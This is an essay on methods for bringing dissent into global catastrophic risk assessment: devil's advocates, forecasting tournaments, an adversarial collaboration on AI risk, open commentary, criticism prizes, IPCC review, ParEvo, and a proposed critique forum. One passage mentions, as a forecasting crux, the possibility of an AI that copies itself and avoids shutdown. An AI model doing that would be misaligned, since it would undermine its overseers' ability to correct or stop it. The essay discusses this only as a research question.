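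Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups repeatedly decide how to divide money between two options. Groups were less likely to stick with a losing choice when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An institute could therefore use a devil's advocate to structure a meeting where people already disagree. It would probably gain less from asking an employee to attack a programme that everyone in the room supports.

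Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge, since a devil's advocate has little to gain from pressing an unpopular argument. After the Church abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. It decided that his argument was irrelevant, but it did hear from a sincere critic. A GCR institute could likewise invite David Thorstad to criticise its estimates instead of asking a colleague to argue his position.

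### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought real dissenters together on a larger scale. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

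The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%, a proportionally larger gap. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them, even the most active, changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither group influenced the other's views much.

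Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. Another had wanted video calls to discuss assumptions and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. One reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

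Part of the disagreement may come from how people express small probabilities. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this at the time. Forum organizers who want to compare estimates should probably ask for them in both forms.

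The institute also had trouble rewarding accuracy, because anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive the reward. It tried giving bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* considers whether bad incentives could explain the results. People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or just known the majority's views better.

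### The adversarial collaboration on AI

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree carry out a joint study and agree on the test in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one held in April and May 2023, after the tournament. It brought together 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI this century was very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, including on video calls. The table gives each group's median answers.

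| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
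| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed much more about how quickly it could take over and whether people would respond in time. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others.

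Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The most useful ones had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, answering one of these top questions would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

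The groups also differed on which questions were most likely to change their minds. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power in harmful ways or help to create lethal technologies. Evidence that reassured one group might therefore leave the other unmoved. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that they partly relied on people they already trusted.

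The project achieved something even though its participants didn't converge. Most could summarise the other side's arguments well, and readers can now see which disagreements are about timing and which are about danger. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found a similar pattern. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each theory held.

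The small sample is a bigger weakness. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff and other effective altruists recommended the concerned experts. The study may therefore have compared two social networks as much as two positions. Other concerned experts, such as academics with no connection to the movement, might have found different cruxes.

The institute has since moved towards questions it can score sooner. In 2025 it checked the tournament's early forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people's short-term accuracy was little guide to whether their long-term estimates were too high or too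 low.

Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also began in 2025, regularly surveys several hundred experts. Members of a standing panel keep making forecasts and can see which ones were wrong, feedback that a single debate can't provide.

### Printing the critics beside the paper

In open peer commentary, a journal accepts a paper, invites other researchers to write short replies, and prints the replies together with the author's response. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has worked this way since 1978. In 1980 it published the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer could never understand language just by running a program, along with 27 commentaries. Philosophers still disagree about the argument, but the journal's readers could find the main objections alongside it.

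Printing a paper together with replies keeps criticism where readers will find it. A journal could have done this for Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, with replies from a disaster researcher, a political theorist and Toby Ord. Readers outside the field would then not have had to search a forum for the arguments on each side.

Authors can still choose which points to answer. With 27 commentaries and limited space, they can easily discuss the weakest objections at length and answer the strongest in a sentence. Commentators may also use the invitation to promote their own theories. I know of no experiment comparing open commentary with ordinary publication, so the case for it rests mainly on convenience and the openness of the record.

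### Prizes for criticism

A prize can attract critics whom an editor would not think to invite. In 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum held a contest for criticism of effective altruism's ideas, organisations or research. It drew 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 winners. The top prizes went to a review of the charity evaluator GiveWell's calculations and to a critique of an influential method for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

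Both top prizes went to detailed technical criticisms that people inside the movement could use. Before the deadline, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had objected that the contest favoured criticism that accepted the movement's basic framework. This is likely in any contest whose sponsors choose the judges, because judges recognise an error in a spreadsheet more easily than a mistake in their own values. The organisers announced the winners about six weeks before FTX went bankrupt, and neither top prize went to an essay about the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried.

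The payments also affect who enters. Prizes averaged about $350 per entry, and only about one entry in eleven won a prize. A forum regular might enjoy writing an essay on those terms, but an outside volcanologist would probably do better to accept a paid review. The organisers also could not make anyone respond to the winning essays, so an organisation could praise a criticism without acting on it.

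### Assessment panels

An assessment panel summarises a whole literature, usually for governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is unusually thorough in handling objections. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review a draft, and the authors have to respond in writing to every comment. Review editors check that the authors have properly considered the important comments, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and responses. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments, or about 330 per author.

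A written response to reviewers doesn't guarantee that an error will be corrected. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage, and a 2010 investigation by an association of science academies concluded that the authors had not considered the reviewers' comments carefully enough.

A search for consensus can also hide extreme outcomes. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. These figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The report stated this, but readers who looked only at the range could miss it. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that year that the emphasis on consensus had played down more extreme possibilities.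 In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range and added that a rise of almost two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

A summary figure can hide dissent. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 5.2%. A minister who saw only the median or the mean would not know that one expert put the chance at 20%.

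More than 100 experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. On questions such as how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, the report describes the range of expert opinion and the gaps in the evidence, and doesn't require contributors to agree on one estimate. This keeps the extreme views visible, but readers generally can't tell which contributors hold each view, how many do, or how well they know the subject.

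The US Supreme Court publishes signed dissents with its rulings. In 1896 John Marshall Harlan was the only justice to dissent from a decision that allowed racial segregation, and later lawyers could build on his reasoning. A GCR assessment could similarly include a short signed statement from any author who rejects a finding. Readers would need to keep in mind that most lone dissents are not vindicated as Harlan's was.

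### The Cambridge ParEvo exercise

*Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for writing stories about the future that does not require participants to agree. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph and puts it online. Each participant anonymously adds a paragraph about what happens next, reads everyone else's, and chooses one to continue. As participants repeat this, the stories branch. If nobody continues a paragraph, that branch ends, but people can still read it.

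The Cambridge centre ran two of these exercises, including one on the future of its own field. Each had eight rounds, and participants wrote 93% of the expected paragraphs in one exercise and 96% in the other. This is a much better record than the tournament's, although the task was much smaller.

Participants then chose the stories they considered most and least likely, and most and least desirable. Some stories were put at opposite extremes by different people. In one exercise, most of these disagreements were about desirability, and in the other, most were about likelihood. The distinction is useful because better evidence may settle a dispute about what is likely, but people who want different futures will have to negotiate.

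Conflict and reconciliation was a main theme of the exercise on the field's future. Beard and colleagues concluded that the community needs ways to resolve conflicts and should plan for how its research might affect the risks it studies. The paper's 14 authors included a volcanologist, a member of the Red Cross movement and Luke Kemp, so the conclusions did not come only from the centre's usual staff.

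The stories are evidence of participants' hopes and fears, not of what will happen. The exercise also drew mainly on people connected with the Cambridge centre, who may have overlooked conflicts that matter more elsewhere. An unpopular idea can disappear in the first round if nobody else wants to continue it. A facilitator could partly correct this by asking participants to continue at least one story they dislike.

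### A design for one forum

A forum could examine one disputed estimate at a time. Suppose a GCR institute puts the chance of a globally catastrophic eruption this century at 2%, and a ministry wants to use this figure. The forum has six months and $40,000.

Three outside societies, for volcanology, agricultural economics and statistics, each choose one critic. They draw a fourth by lot from qualified applicants, to give a chance to people none of the societies would nominate. All candidates first state their own view of the estimate, and at least two of the four critics must already disagree with it. No critic may have worked with the people who made the estimate or received money from the institute's main donors in the past three years.

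A donor gives the societies the whole budget before they choose anyone, and can't take it back. Each critic gets $5,000, whatever they conclude. The authors share $5,000 for their replies, an independent editor gets $10,000, and $5,000 pays for a follow-up. The total is a third of what the 2022 contest spent on prizes.

Each critic can submit up to ten numbered objections. The authors agree before the forum starts to answer every objection within six weeks, in one of four ways:

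1. They accept it and change the estimate.
2. They accept it but show that it makes little difference.
3. They reject it and explain why.
4. They say that they can't settle it and name the evidence that would.

The editor, who comes from another field, returns any answer that doesn't address the objection. If the authors don't answer an objection in time, the editor publishes it with a note saying so. A donor that uses the estimate to decide on grants also has to answer the objections that affect those decisions.

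The authors and critics then meet by video for two half-days, because several tournament participants found written comments too slow. Everyone gives an estimate before and after the meeting, as a percentage and as odds. Each critic can write one final reply, so the argument doesn't go on indefinitely.

The editor publishes the objections, answers, funding, individual estimates and any signed minority statements. A two-page summary for the ministry gives the full range of estimates and lists the unresolved disputes. For a forum on engineered pathogens, a biosecurity specialist would first have to check the documents in confidence and remove dangerous details.

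The authors could still reject all 40 objections, and the critics might share a mistaken assumption. An institute might submit only its safest estimates, so ministries and other outside users should also be able to nominate some. After two years, the editor checks whether the institute, the donor and the ministry still use the old figure and, if they do, asks why. If users nominate ten estimates, the organisers could choose five by lottery for the forum, then compare how many in each group their authors later correct. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they would show whether the forum ever changes anything.
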